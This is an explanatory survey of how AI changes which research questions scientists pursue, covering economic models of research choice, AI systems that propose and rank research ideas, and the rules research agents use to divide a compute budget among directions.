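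In one model, all questions lie on a line. Their answers follow a random path along it, so a known answer is a better guide to nearby questions than to distant ones. A decision-maker, standing for society, uses the known answers to guess the rest and acts on a guess only if its uncertainty is below some limit *q*. Researchers choose a question and how hard to search for its answer. They can "expand" knowledge beyond the furthest known point or "deepen" it by filling a gap between two known points. Their reward is proportional to how much the discovery improves decisions.

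A step of length *d* beyond the frontier is worth

*d* − *d*²/(6*q*)

The first term counts the new questions that now lie between two known answers. The second subtracts for uncertainty, which is greater in wider gaps. If research costs almost nothing, the best step is 3*q* long and worth 1.5*q*. Higher costs make researchers take shorter steps, but never shorter than 2*q*. Filling a gap is worth more than expanding only if the gap is longer than about 4.3*q*, and steps of 3*q* never leave a gap that big. Researchers therefore move outwards in a regular "ladder" and don't go back to fill gaps.

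Carnehl and Schneider find that these steps are shorter than is best for society and that researchers fail too often. Each researcher ignores how a discovery will help later researchers. A funder can improve on this by occasionally paying for a "moonshot", a question so far from existing knowledge that its answer has little immediate use. Later researchers then fill in the gap, which is easier because they have a known answer on each side. The policy is worthwhile if society is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

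The answer to a moonshot of 6*q* is worth about 1.15*q* at first, less than an ordinary step. Filling in the middle of the gap then adds about 1.85*q*, bringing the total to 3*q*. Two ordinary steps also give 3*q*, and half of that comes with the first step. So if research is free, the moonshot only delays the benefit. It can be worthwhile only when research is costly. The uncertainty in the middle of the gap is half what a researcher faces on an ordinary step outwards, so searching there costs less. This is consistent with *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026), where an ideal planner in a costless, two-period version never expands and then goes back to deepen. Gans therefore calls the case for moonshots a second-best one.

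Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, had already added AI to the model. The decision-maker gets a tool that perfectly answers every question between two known points, provided the points are no further apart than the tool's range. It is no help when the points are further apart or when the question lies outside them. Given a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams, such a tool might predict the effect of 30 but not of 100. Although the tool does no research, it changes which research is most useful.

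The tool removes the penalty for uncertainty, so the value of a step within its range equals the step's full length. Suppose distance is measured in milligrams, *q* is 10 and research costs almost nothing. Without AI, a researcher tests a dose 30 milligrams above the highest dose whose effect is known, and the result is worth 15.

| Range of the AI tool | Researcher's best step | Worth of the step |
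|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 30 mg, ignoring the tool | 15 |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | 20 |
| 40 mg | 40 mg | 40 |

Researchers ignore a weak tool, shorten their steps to suit a moderate one and lengthen them to suit a strong one. They switch at ranges of 1.5*q* and 3*q*, or 15 and 30 milligrams here. Gans calls the middle case working "to the AI". Research in that case is less novel but worth more than before, so a fall in novelty does not by itself show that AI has harmed science. The harm would be to later researchers. A planner who cared about them would keep to longer steps until the tool's range was larger, so for a period scientists have adapted to AI too early.

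The tool also makes some gaps more attractive to fill. If two known doses are 36 milligrams apart and the tool's range is 20, one test in the middle lets it cover the whole gap. Gans counts the gain as 36, the full length. But doctors could already make rough guesses about the doses in between, and those guesses are worth 14.4 in the model. The gain should therefore be 21.6, which is still twice the gain without AI.

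Gans draws two lessons for funders that are hard to combine. First, capable AI makes moonshots more valuable, because one further discovery can allow the tool to cover the gap they leave. Second, funders can worry less about novelty and should instead help projects succeed, because scientists with a good enough tool already choose questions far from existing knowledge. Gans also fears a "streetlight effect" in which, if AI use reveals the questions decision-makers ask most, scientists may crowd around those and neglect the rest.

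There is little evidence so far. Gans points out that since AlphaFold, structural biologists have concentrated on proteins it handles poorly, such as large complexes and flexible regions. This fits the idea that scientists work at the edge of what AI can do, but it doesn't show that anyone has chosen questions closer to existing knowledge so that AI can handle them. Gans suggests looking for natural experiments, in which governments or firms change how they make decisions.

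The model's biggest omission is AI that does research. Gans assumes that AI fills in between known answers and never goes beyond them, which is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Gans also assumes that the tool's range is fixed, whereas real scientists might choose a longer step today if they expect a better tool next year. Scientists in the model earn exactly what their discoveries are worth to decision-makers. Scientists whose careers depend on counts of papers and citations have different incentives, and might use a moderate tool to take shorter steps than the model predicts.

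### Which candidate to test next

Much of applied science is a search through a huge number of candidates for one that works. Forty chemical building blocks, each present or absent, give about a trillion combinations. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models the use of predictions to decide which candidates to test.

A predictive model, which can be a scientist's intuition or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success. The researcher tests the candidates in order, starting with the most likely to succeed. Each test costs *c*, and a success is worth 1, so a candidate is worth testing if its probability is at least *c*. The search stops at the first success, or when no remaining candidate is worth testing.

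Better predictions shift probability towards the candidates at the top of the list. The table below uses invented numbers and a test cost of 0.05, so only candidates with at least a 5% chance are worth testing.

| | Intuition | AI forecast 1 | AI forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of the top five candidates | 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6% | 40, 20, 10, 3 and 3% | 30, 4, 4, 4 and 4% |
| Most tests worth running | 5 | 3 | 1 |
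| Chance of a success | 34% | 57% | 30% |
| Average number of tests | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Expected value after costs | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

With forecast 1, the researcher succeeds more often with fewer tests. This is the main result, which Agrawal and colleagues call "better, faster, cheaper" innovation. But forecast 2 shows that a better prediction can also make a discovery less likely. It identifies one strong candidate and rates the others too low to be worth testing, so the researcher gives up after a single failure. That is the right decision for a firm that pays for its own tests, but it may be wrong for society if the discovery would benefit people who don't pay the firm. Better predictions can also increase the number of tests if they identify many candidates that are worth the cost.

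The order changes when successes differ in value. A 1979 result by the economist Martin Weitzman implies that, of two candidates with the same expected value, the researcher should first test the one with the lower chance of success and the higher payoff. If the riskier candidate succeeds, the search can end with a large prize, and if it fails, the researcher can still test the safer one. Caution therefore makes less sense at the start of a search than at the end, at least for someone who can tolerate a few failures.

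The speed of testing also matters. If a test takes a day, it makes sense to run one at a time and stop at the first success. That is too slow when each test takes a year, so the researcher should test several candidates at once, though this wastes some tests. With the intuition column's numbers, only four candidates are worth testing together, and the expected value after costs falls from 0.13 to 0.10, not counting the time saved.

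Agrawal and colleagues conclude that laboratories tend to run either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. Fast sequential testing may be better for society, but a field can get stuck with slow testing, because faster laboratories are worth building only if predictions are good, and good predictions are worth less without fast laboratories. Governments could help by funding automated laboratories, and Canada announced a large grant for them in 2023. Testing is likely to be the bottleneck as predictions improve. Both better suggestions and a third furnace would have helped the spinel campaign.

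The basic model leaves out rivals and learning, though Agrawal and colleagues sketch how to add both. A researcher who has rivals may prefer a problem with worse predictions but fewer competitors. Testing an unlikely candidate can also be worthwhile if the result will improve later predictions. This trade-off between immediate success and learning also arises in budget rules inside AI agents.

A more serious problem is that the researcher assumes the predicted probabilities are accurate. The fast simulations used to screen solid electrolytes, for example, make ions look more mobile than they are. A researcher who trusted these simulations would run too many tests, and might run them in the wrong order if the error were larger for some crystal families than for others.

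The model also starts after most of the agenda has been set. Somebody has already chosen the disease, the protein and the candidate molecules, and has decided how much a success is worth. That value determines how many tests are worth running, and ranking the molecules more accurately can't establish it.

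## How AI systems propose research questions

A question recommender is an AI system that predicts or suggests what researchers should study next. To be useful, it needs some research taste, the skill of judging in advance which ideas and questions will be worth the effort. Early recommenders returned pairs of topics, and people had to find a question in them. Current ones write whole proposals, and some agents choose a question and research it on their own.

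### Predicting links between concepts

The simplest method turns a field's papers into a network. Each concept, such as "speech recognition", is a point, and two concepts are linked once they appear together in a paper's title or abstract. The studies of caution in biomedical chemistry used similar links between chemicals to examine scientists' past work. A recommender uses the network from a past year to predict which unlinked pairs will later be linked.

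Mario Krenn and colleagues built a standard test of predicting which AI research concepts will appear together in future papers. The network in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) has over 64,000 concepts, drawn from more than 100,000 papers. These concepts form about 2.1 billion pairs, far more than anyone could look through. In a 2021 competition on the same task, entrants got a network covering 1994 to 2017 and had to estimate how likely two concepts were to appear together later. Valente (2022) describes one entry in *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power*.

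Krenn's team compared ten methods. To their surprise, the best ones relied on hand-picked features of the concept network rather than on a neural network that learned everything from the raw data. One simple feature is the number of links a concept already has.

An accurate forecast shows that a field's next topics follow partly from its present ones. It is weak evidence of research taste, because a likely topic may not be worth pursuing. It also isn't a research question, since predicting that a paper will combine "reinforcement learning" and "crop yield" doesn't specify what to find out about them.

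### Adding who knows what

Discoveries also depend on who is in a position to make them. A material may suit a purpose, but nobody will try it if the people working on that purpose haven't heard of it. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, point out that models trained on published findings typically ignore the scientists who produced those findings. Their network includes authors as well as materials and properties.

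The program takes random walks through this network. A walk might go from a property to a paper that mentions it, then to one of the paper's authors, then to another paper by that author and finally to a material in that paper. If many walks from a property end at the same material, people who know about one tend to know about the other, so somebody will probably test the material for that property soon.

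Sourati and Evans compared this with an earlier program that learned from the text of millions of materials science abstracts and took no account of the scientists. Including the scientists roughly doubled the forecasts' precision, meaning the share of predicted discoveries that scientists went on to make. So when a material's promise is judged by what scientists do next, a good part of that apparent promise is how convenient the material is to study.

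The same information can also steer a program away from ideas that scientists are likely to have. In *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, an earlier version of the work, Sourati and Evans (2021) ask why anyone should build AI to imitate scientists when the world already has tens of millions of scientists and engineers. They tune the program to look for "alien" hypotheses, which are combinations that seem scientifically promising but that few people are in a position to think of. If the burden of knowledge keeps specialists from seeing questions that span two specialities, such a program might find some of them.

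Alien hypotheses, which scientists aren't expected to reach for a long time, are harder to test than forecasts. Researchers can check a forecast by waiting to see whether scientists publish the discovery, but they need a calculation or an experiment to confirm an alien hypothesis. There may also be good reasons why nobody has studied a material, such as toxicity or a tendency to fall apart in humid air, and a paper's abstract seldom lists the materials its authors rejected.

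### Learning from expert ratings

A developer can ask scientists what they find interesting instead of waiting to see what they do. Gu and Krenn (2024) did this on a large scale in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* with SciMuse, a system that suggests joint projects for pairs of scientists.

SciMuse extracts concepts from the titles and abstracts of each scientist's recent papers and looks them up in a network of 123,128 concepts drawn from more than 58 million papers. It then gives OpenAI's GPT-4 up to seven paper titles per scientist, usually with a pair of concepts to combine, and asks for a "creative and surprising" project. GPT-4 drafts several ways to bring the two areas together, criticises and revises them, and returns a title, an objective and some research questions.

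Gu and Krenn invited 267 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate AI-generated research ideas, and 110 took part. Each received 48 suggestions for collaborations with an unnamed colleague. They gave 4,451 ratings on a scale from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but 24.9% of the ideas got a 4 or a 5.

The suggestions came in equal numbers from three versions of the system:

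| Concepts given to GPT-4 | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A pair that a model expected to attract citations | 2.35 | 23.3% |
| A random pair | 2.45 | 25.2% |
| None, only the paper titles | 2.41 | 26.2% |

Using the network of 58 million papers therefore did not make the ideas more interesting. Pairs of concepts with high predicted citations were rated slightly less interesting than random pairs, although this difference could be due to chance. The citation model favoured heavily cited, well-connected concepts, but the group leaders tended to find ideas about such concepts boring. A recommender that predicts impact well may therefore be bad at predicting interest.

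The network did help sort the suggestions. Gu and Krenn trained a small neural network on the ratings, using only facts about each concept pair and none of the text. Its top-ranked suggestion got a 4 or a 5 about 51% of the time, compared with about 24% for a random one. GPT-4o, which saw no ratings, ranked the ideas by comparing them two at a time, and its top choice scored that high 46% of the time. A scientist who reads only the first few suggestions would see roughly twice as many good ones as in a random selection. Gu and Krenn have not yet tested whether choosing concepts this way leads to better new ideas.

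People may not do much better than an average of 2.40. In a small comparison, seven doctoral students wrote 148 ideas for six group leaders in physics-related fields, using the same kind of information as the models. The leaders gave a 4 or a 5 to 29.1% of the students' ideas, 25.0% of GPT-4's and 32.5% of those from a newer model, GPT-5.2. These differences are too small to support any conclusion. The students also had only ten minutes per idea and no internet, so we can learn little from the comparison about what a scientist could do in a week. The ratings do suggest that group leaders find most proposed collaborations dull, whether a person or a model proposes them.

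An idea can be interesting without being worth pursuing. Gu and Krenn count an idea as interesting if it deserves further thought or discussion, before anyone considers its cost. The group leaders preferred projects with colleagues whose work was close to their own, and the data can't show whether the ideas for those projects were better or just more familiar.

### Generating, criticising and ranking

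Google's Co-Scientist, which Natarajan helped to build, starts from a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the process. Several AI agents generate hypotheses, debate them and develop the better ones further. The hypotheses then compete in pairs, and simulated reviews decide the winner. The system ranks them with a version of Elo, the chess rating system, in which beating a strong opponent raises a player's rating more than beating a weak one. Language models therefore do most of the selecting before the scientist sees the remaining hypotheses.

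Co-Scientist's most famous test used a question that researchers had answered but not yet published. Most viruses that infect bacteria use a tail to inject their DNA, but some have no tail of their own. Tiago Dias da Costa of Imperial College London and colleagues had spent years working out how these viruses infect bacteria, and found that they use the tails of other viruses. The question matters for antibiotic resistance because virus-like particles can carry genes from one bacterium to another. Co-Scientist's main hypothesis matched the team's result. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) explains that a pending patent had kept the result out of print, so Co-Scientist could not have read it.

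The match is good evidence that the system can find a hypothesis experts would pursue, since experts had pursued this one. It is weaker evidence that the system could have saved them years, because they may have spent most of that time on experiments. The literature may also have contained strong hints of the result, even if it did not contain the result. The biologists had already supplied the question, so the system did not have to notice that there was something to explain.

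In a study of liver fibrosis (severe scarring of the liver), the scientists didn't know the answer beforehand. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, they used a single prompt asking for testable hypotheses about treating fibrosis through epigenomic mechanisms (chemical changes that alter a gene's activity but not its sequence). The prompt left more open than the virus question did, but people had still picked the disease and the type of mechanism. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that laboratory experiments supported some of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, and that few such systems have gone beyond judging ideas to testing them.

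Nature Asia (2026) reports that the developers of Co-Scientist and of Robin, a similar system, both say a scientist would always be involved. A case from July 2026, which Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells from a feature by Elie Dolgin in *Nature*, shows how much that can matter. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers. Overnight, the system reviewed more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one.

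Clusters of proteins switch on the gene, and the usual plan is to dissolve them, as a company co-founded by Pertl's supervisor is trying to do. The surviving proposal from Co-Scientist was to stick the clusters together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Pertl's colleague Kalon Overholt said the group had never thought of anything like it.

Pertl and Overholt spent nearly an hour correcting the system's interpretation of the question before the search began. It had treated the protein clusters as the drug instead of the target. It had also assumed that such clusters always activate genes, when some do the opposite. Without these corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem, and only someone who knew the biology could have spotted the errors.

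Some weeks later, Pertl ran the same request again, adding the time and budget of a doctorate as limits, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. This may well have been the right answer, since much larger projects on MYC have failed. But it makes the first result less useful to Pertl, because that ranking had in effect compared the ideas by their expected gain and left out most of the time and money they would take, which a student has to consider when choosing a question.

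### Leaving the question to the agent

People can also give AI systems a much vaguer goal. Anthropic asked its Claude models to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, which Anthropic narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Outside scientists found this intriguing but preliminary, since nobody yet knows what the sequences do. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. If the two finds were independent, the agents picked out something that a specialist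 also found interesting, though the overlap makes their discovery less original.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, left the choice of question to an agent. Fujimura separates three decisions: setting the research area, choosing a specific question and selecting which results to show. In earlier demonstrations of AI scientists, people set the area and selected the results, while the systems came up with ideas within those limits. In this study, a person set a broad area in a sentence or two, the agent chose the question, and Fujimura reported all five evaluation runs, good or bad.

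The agent ran on an OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, and followed written instructions for choosing a question:

1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind, and give them at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. List at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later. Work out what each makes possible, look for fields outside computer science where this removes an obstacle, and write at least twelve questions.
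3. Check each question for common faults. For example, the study may not need the new technology, someone may already have done it, its answer may follow from definitions, or no possible answer would change anyone's decision.
4. Search for earlier work on the best five questions, run quick feasibility tests on the best three, and score all of them on seven scales.
5. Send the best five to a different model for criticism, without the scores.
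6. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, after narrowing any that scored badly on feasibility.

Fujimura arrived at this procedure through 13 development runs, revising the instructions after each one. The topics shifted most when the sentences about the research area changed. Six of the runs show the pattern:

| Run | Model | What the instructions said about the area | Candidate questions | Study chosen |
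|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gpt-6-sol | Nothing | 2, both mathematical | A version of the birthday problem in probability |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science; problems of the AI era welcome | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for it | Edits that coding agents' tools misapply without warning |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | 16 of 19 about AI behaviour or research practice | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
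| 9 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 11 of 15 about computer systems | Document retrieval |
| 11 | gpt-6.1-sol | Any field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 about societal problems | Measurements of PFAS, a group of pollutants, in drinking water |
| 12 | gpt-6.1-sol | The same hint, starting from recent technologies | 15 of 17 about societal problems | Forecasts from wastewater monitoring |

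The instructions for run 11 removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence saying that the field was unrestricted and suggesting themes such as discovering societal problems with open data. The same model had proposed nothing about society in run 10, but almost all of its proposals in run 11 were about society. Fujimura rightly describes this as a change of area rather than more freedom, since no run removed the field restriction at this stage without also suggesting such themes.

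Details of the instructions unrelated to the topic may also have affected which questions the agents proposed. In run 10, the instructions limited the agent's storage and computing, and 7 of its 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. Fujimura suspects that the agent drew its topics from its working conditions. In run 13, Claude Opus 5.5 read the instructions in Japanese and based 14 of its 15 questions on Japanese institutions and data. gpt-6.1-sol had also been given instructions in Japanese, but it based none of its questions on Japanese institutions or data.

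These were not controlled experiments, because the model and other parts of the instructions often changed at the same time. The new text for run 11 also named different readers and ruled out topics derived from the agent's resource limits. Still, a shift from none of 15 candidates to 14 of 15 is unlikely to be due to chance. Whoever writes the sentence about the area sets much of the agenda, perhaps without realising it.

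Fujimura then froze the system and reported five runs, one of them a pilot that he decided to count after seeing three of the later results. The agents took 33 to 72 minutes to choose a question and produced a paper each time on one laptop, with no research advice from people. They wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment. But four of the five chosen studies used numerical summaries of satellite images, and two of the five were about classifying wetlands with the same US inventory. The requirements for recent technology, open data and a public source of correct answers left few options, so the agents made similar choices even though no run could see another.

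In run 18, for example, the second-highest-scoring question was whether software that separates sounds would preserve faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because it couldn't get the software. A human researcher might have written to the developers. The outside criticism improved how each study made its comparisons, but never changed which question the agent chose.

Two AI models reviewed the finished papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They rated the papers high on correctness but low on novelty and generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the design of the study. No human has evaluated the papers yet, and Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed the drafts during the runs, also drafted Fujimura's account of them. The agents were able to finish everything they started, and Fujimura concludes that the weakest point is now choosing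 a question that matters and whose answer isn't already built into the study.

### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known comparison between AI and expert ideas. It covered natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and specifically ways of instructing language models. Forty-nine researchers each had ten days to write one idea on one of seven topics, for $300 and a possible $1,000 bonus. An agent running on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics.

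The agent searched for relevant papers and then generated 4,000 short ideas per topic. Only about 200 of these (5%) were not near-copies of another idea, even though the instructions listed the earlier titles and asked the agent not to repeat them. To pick the best, the model compared ideas in pairs over five rounds. Si and colleagues had tested this ranking method on conference submissions, where it told an accepted paper from a rejected one 71.4% of the time.

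A language model rewrote all the ideas, human and AI, in the same style, and one of the researchers checked that the content of the human ideas had not changed. Seventy-nine experts then reviewed the ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They rated the AI ideas as more novel, averaging 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The AI ideas seemed slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure.

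A follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the better-rated ideas led to better research. It randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the first study, with 24 receiving an idea from the AI and 19 an idea from a person. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Fifty-eight experts reviewed the resulting short papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

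| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their advantage and ended up behind on every measure. With only 43 projects, these final differences could be due to chance. The study's firmest result is that scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, which is unlikely to be chance. Poor work by the people assigned AI ideas probably did not cause the larger fall, because reviewers rated both groups about equally on following the idea and on code quality. However, those assigned AI ideas spent fewer hours, averaging 94 against 113.

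Before the experiments were run, reviewers had to guess whether a method would work. Afterwards they could look at the results, and they also noticed weaknesses in the experiments that they couldn't see in the proposals. The way the agent selected ideas may have made the fall steeper, because it kept a few dozen out of thousands for looking good on paper, which favours ideas that look better than they are.

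A panel of specialists reading the proposals could not reliably tell which of these small projects would go well. Scores before and after the work were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to turn out less exciting than the others. Funders allocate most research money through this kind of expert review.

### What the tests reveal about research taste

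Each of these tests measures something related to research taste, but a system could do well on any of them without having much of it.

| Test | What a good result shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting later papers | The system can tell what scientists will do | Money, fashion and convenience drive what scientists do |
| Experts' interest, as with SciMuse | Experts would give the idea more thought | The idea is close to the expert's own work |
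| A laboratory experiment, as with Co-Scientist | The hypothesis held up | People had posed a good question |
| AI reviewers, as in Fujimura | Another model finds the work sound | The models share the same preferences |
| Expert review after people carry out the ideas, as in Si and colleagues | The idea led to good research | Luck, if there are few projects |

AI review is the cheapest of these tests but looks the least trustworthy for novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, collected research questions from recent papers and had models write their own. AI judges consistently rated the models' questions as highly novel, especially when comparing them directly with the human ones. Human experts disagreed. Many of the generated questions were narrow or stayed close to the paper that had prompted them, and the AI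 judges often missed this unless instructed to look for it. This is a serious problem for any recommender that uses language models to rank its own ideas, including Co-Scientist and Fujimura's agent.

Human judges also have weaknesses. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI proposals. When the systems were of similar strength, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 53 to 59% of cases, depending on the criterion. Their overall verdicts also correlated closely with how specific a proposal was. Specific plans are useful, but a language model can add methodological detail to a bad idea as easily as to a good one.

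The largest recent test applies the approach of the early forecasts to whole proposals. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with the papers that researchers published in the same areas in 2026. A language model summarised each proposal and paper under five headings, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and a judge looked for matches, with rare kinds of match counting for more.

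Human papers scored only 11 to 14% when compared with one another, because researchers in a field mostly do different things. The AI proposals reached about 18% of that human level. They often shared the human papers' problems and motivations but seldom their concrete approaches. Neither generating up to 17 times as many proposals nor giving the agents a map of popular topics closed the gap. Models whose training data might have included the 2026 papers did no better than older ones.

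An AI proposal that doesn't match a human paper could be a neglected opportunity, like the alien hypotheses of Sourati and Evans, since researchers' own choices reflect habit and career risk as well as merit. So Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing their source. The AI proposals scored closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected success. Those that resembled no human paper did worst.

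This makes it less likely that the agents were finding good questions that people had overlooked. But the experts were again predicting success from a written plan, and such predictions had proved unreliable in the follow-up by Si and colleagues. The experts may also have marked down approaches they didn't recognise. At least four of the six models were smaller and cheaper, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models of late 2026 could do considerably better. To find out, someone would have to repeat the follow-up with those models and have people, or perhaps by now other agents, carry out the ideas.

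## How AI agents divide a budget among research directions

An agent that can write dozens of proposals in an hour soon has more than it can test. Every test uses compute, and some also use laboratory time, so the agent needs a rule for deciding which proposal to try next. Most rules in use are simple, and the elaborate ones don't reliably do better.

### Exploration and exploitation

The main difficulty is choosing between improving something that already works (exploitation) and trying something new (exploration). Exploration usually uses some of the budget now and helps only if enough is left to apply what was learned.

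Suppose an agent has written a program that scores 50 points out of 100, and each further attempt to improve it adds 1 point. The agent also has an idea for a different program, which takes one attempt to test and has a 1 in 4 chance of working. If it works, the new program also starts at 50 points but gains 5 with each further attempt.

| Attempts left | Score from improving the old program | Average score from trying the new idea first |
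|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 68 |
| 3 | 53 | 54 |
| 2 | 52 | 52 |
| 1 | 51 | 50 |

The agent should try the new idea if it has ten attempts left, even though three times out of four this will lower its final score by one point. If it has only one attempt left, it should stick with the old program, because even if the new idea worked, no attempts would remain to build on it. The idea is equally promising in both cases, so a good rule must depend on the remaining budget as well as the results so far.

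### Simple rules

AutoResearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, always exploits its best result so far. An agent edits a program that trains an AI model, trains the model for a fixed time and keeps the edit only if the score improves. Otherwise it undoes the edit and tries another. The agent spends no time developing weak alternatives, but it also discards any change that lowers the score at first and would have led to a higher one later.

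AIDE, an agent from the company Weco AI, explores at the start. It keeps all its programs in a tree, where each branch is an attempt to improve an earlier program. The agent chooses its next step by a fixed rule, which Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIDE*. It writes new programs from scratch until it has a set number, then repairs any broken program that hasn't reached its repair limit. If there is nothing to write or repair, it improves an existing program, usually the best one.

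The AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI and its academic partners, also searches a tree, but its designers settled much of the division of effort in advance. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe four stages in *The AI Scientist-v2*: building a prototype, tuning it, running the main experiments and removing parts to see which ones matter. At each step, the system picks a broken experiment with a fixed probability. Otherwise, a language model picks the most promising working experiment based on results and graphs. The first stage ends when a prototype runs, and the second when results are stable on at least two datasets. The last two continue until their compute runs out.

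Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model writes variations on some of the better ones, a separate program scores them, and the best of the new programs become the starting points for the next round. *RankEvolve* (2026), which uses the same approach to improve search engines, explains that keeping a population helps because always altering the best program would soon stall the search.

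A population of programs helps only if it stays varied. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind has published few details of how AlphaEvolve keeps its population varied, but describes the method in OpenEvolve, an open-source version. OpenEvolve sorts programs into a grid by features such as complexity, and a new program is compared only with the one already in its cell, so a long, clumsy program can survive if it is the best of its kind. OpenEvolve also divides the population into "islands" that develop mostly separately. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), agents see the best programs from neighbouring islands and decide whether to use them.

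*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 18 machine-learning tasks. Every agent had the same language model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. The scores below show the average improvement as a share of the range between the worst and best possible results.

| Agent | Rule | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Extend the current best, then branch out if progress stalls | 0.208 |
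| The AI Scientist-v2 | Search a tree in four stages | 0.193 |
| AutoResearch | Always extend the current best | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Write several programs, then mostly improve the best | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolve a population | 0.151 |

AutoResearch almost tied with The AI Scientist-v2, which has a far more complicated rule for dividing its budget. AutoResearch ranked first on tasks where small edits often helped but sixth on tasks where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues built AdaptiveSearch to do well on both kinds of task. It behaves like AutoResearch until the score stops improving, then divides the remaining experiments among several of the best versions so far. Its lead is encouraging, but Zou and colleagues designed it after seeing how the other agents did on the same 18 tasks, so it needs a test on new ones.

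### How PrimeScientist chooses

*PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that considers its remaining budget when choosing among research directions. One agent, the "reflector", writes research plans, and another, the "executor", carries them out, including the coding, experiments and analysis. Both draw on one budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, so tokens used for planning are no longer available for carrying out the plans.

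Before each decision, the system's state consists of the task, the plans written so far, their results and token use, and the remaining budget. The system can write more plans or execute one, and it stops when the budget runs out. Its objective is the highest score from any single attempt, so a failed attempt uses up tokens but does not lower the final score.

The plans form a tree. The reflector writes the first plan from the task description, and the executor tests it. The reflector then reads the results and proposes up to three "child" plans, each of which should change something substantial, such as the hypothesis or the experimental design. It also estimates how promising each child is, from 0 to 1. The tree can therefore hold untested plans, whereas AIDE's tree holds only programs that have already run.

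The system starts at the first plan and moves down the tree, picking among the children at random but favouring the better ones. If it reaches an untested plan, the executor tests it. If it reaches a tested plan with no children to choose from, the reflector writes some. The same procedure therefore determines both which direction to pursue and whether to plan or experiment.

The chance of picking a child *v* is proportional to its weight. For a child that the executor has already tested, the weight is

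*w*(*v*) = *Q*(*v*)^α, with α = min(1/*r*, 10)

where *Q*(*v*) is the value of the branch that starts at *v*, and *r* is the share of the budget that is left. Suppose one branch has a value of 0.6 and another has a value of 0.5.

| Budget left | α | Weights of the two branches | Chance of choosing the better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 55% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.36 and 0.25 | 59% |
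| 25% | 4 | 0.130 and 0.063 | 67% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 0.0060 and 0.0010 | 86% |

The system divides its choices almost evenly at first and still explores a good deal halfway through. It concentrates on the better branch only near the end, when little time is left to make use of an unexpected result.

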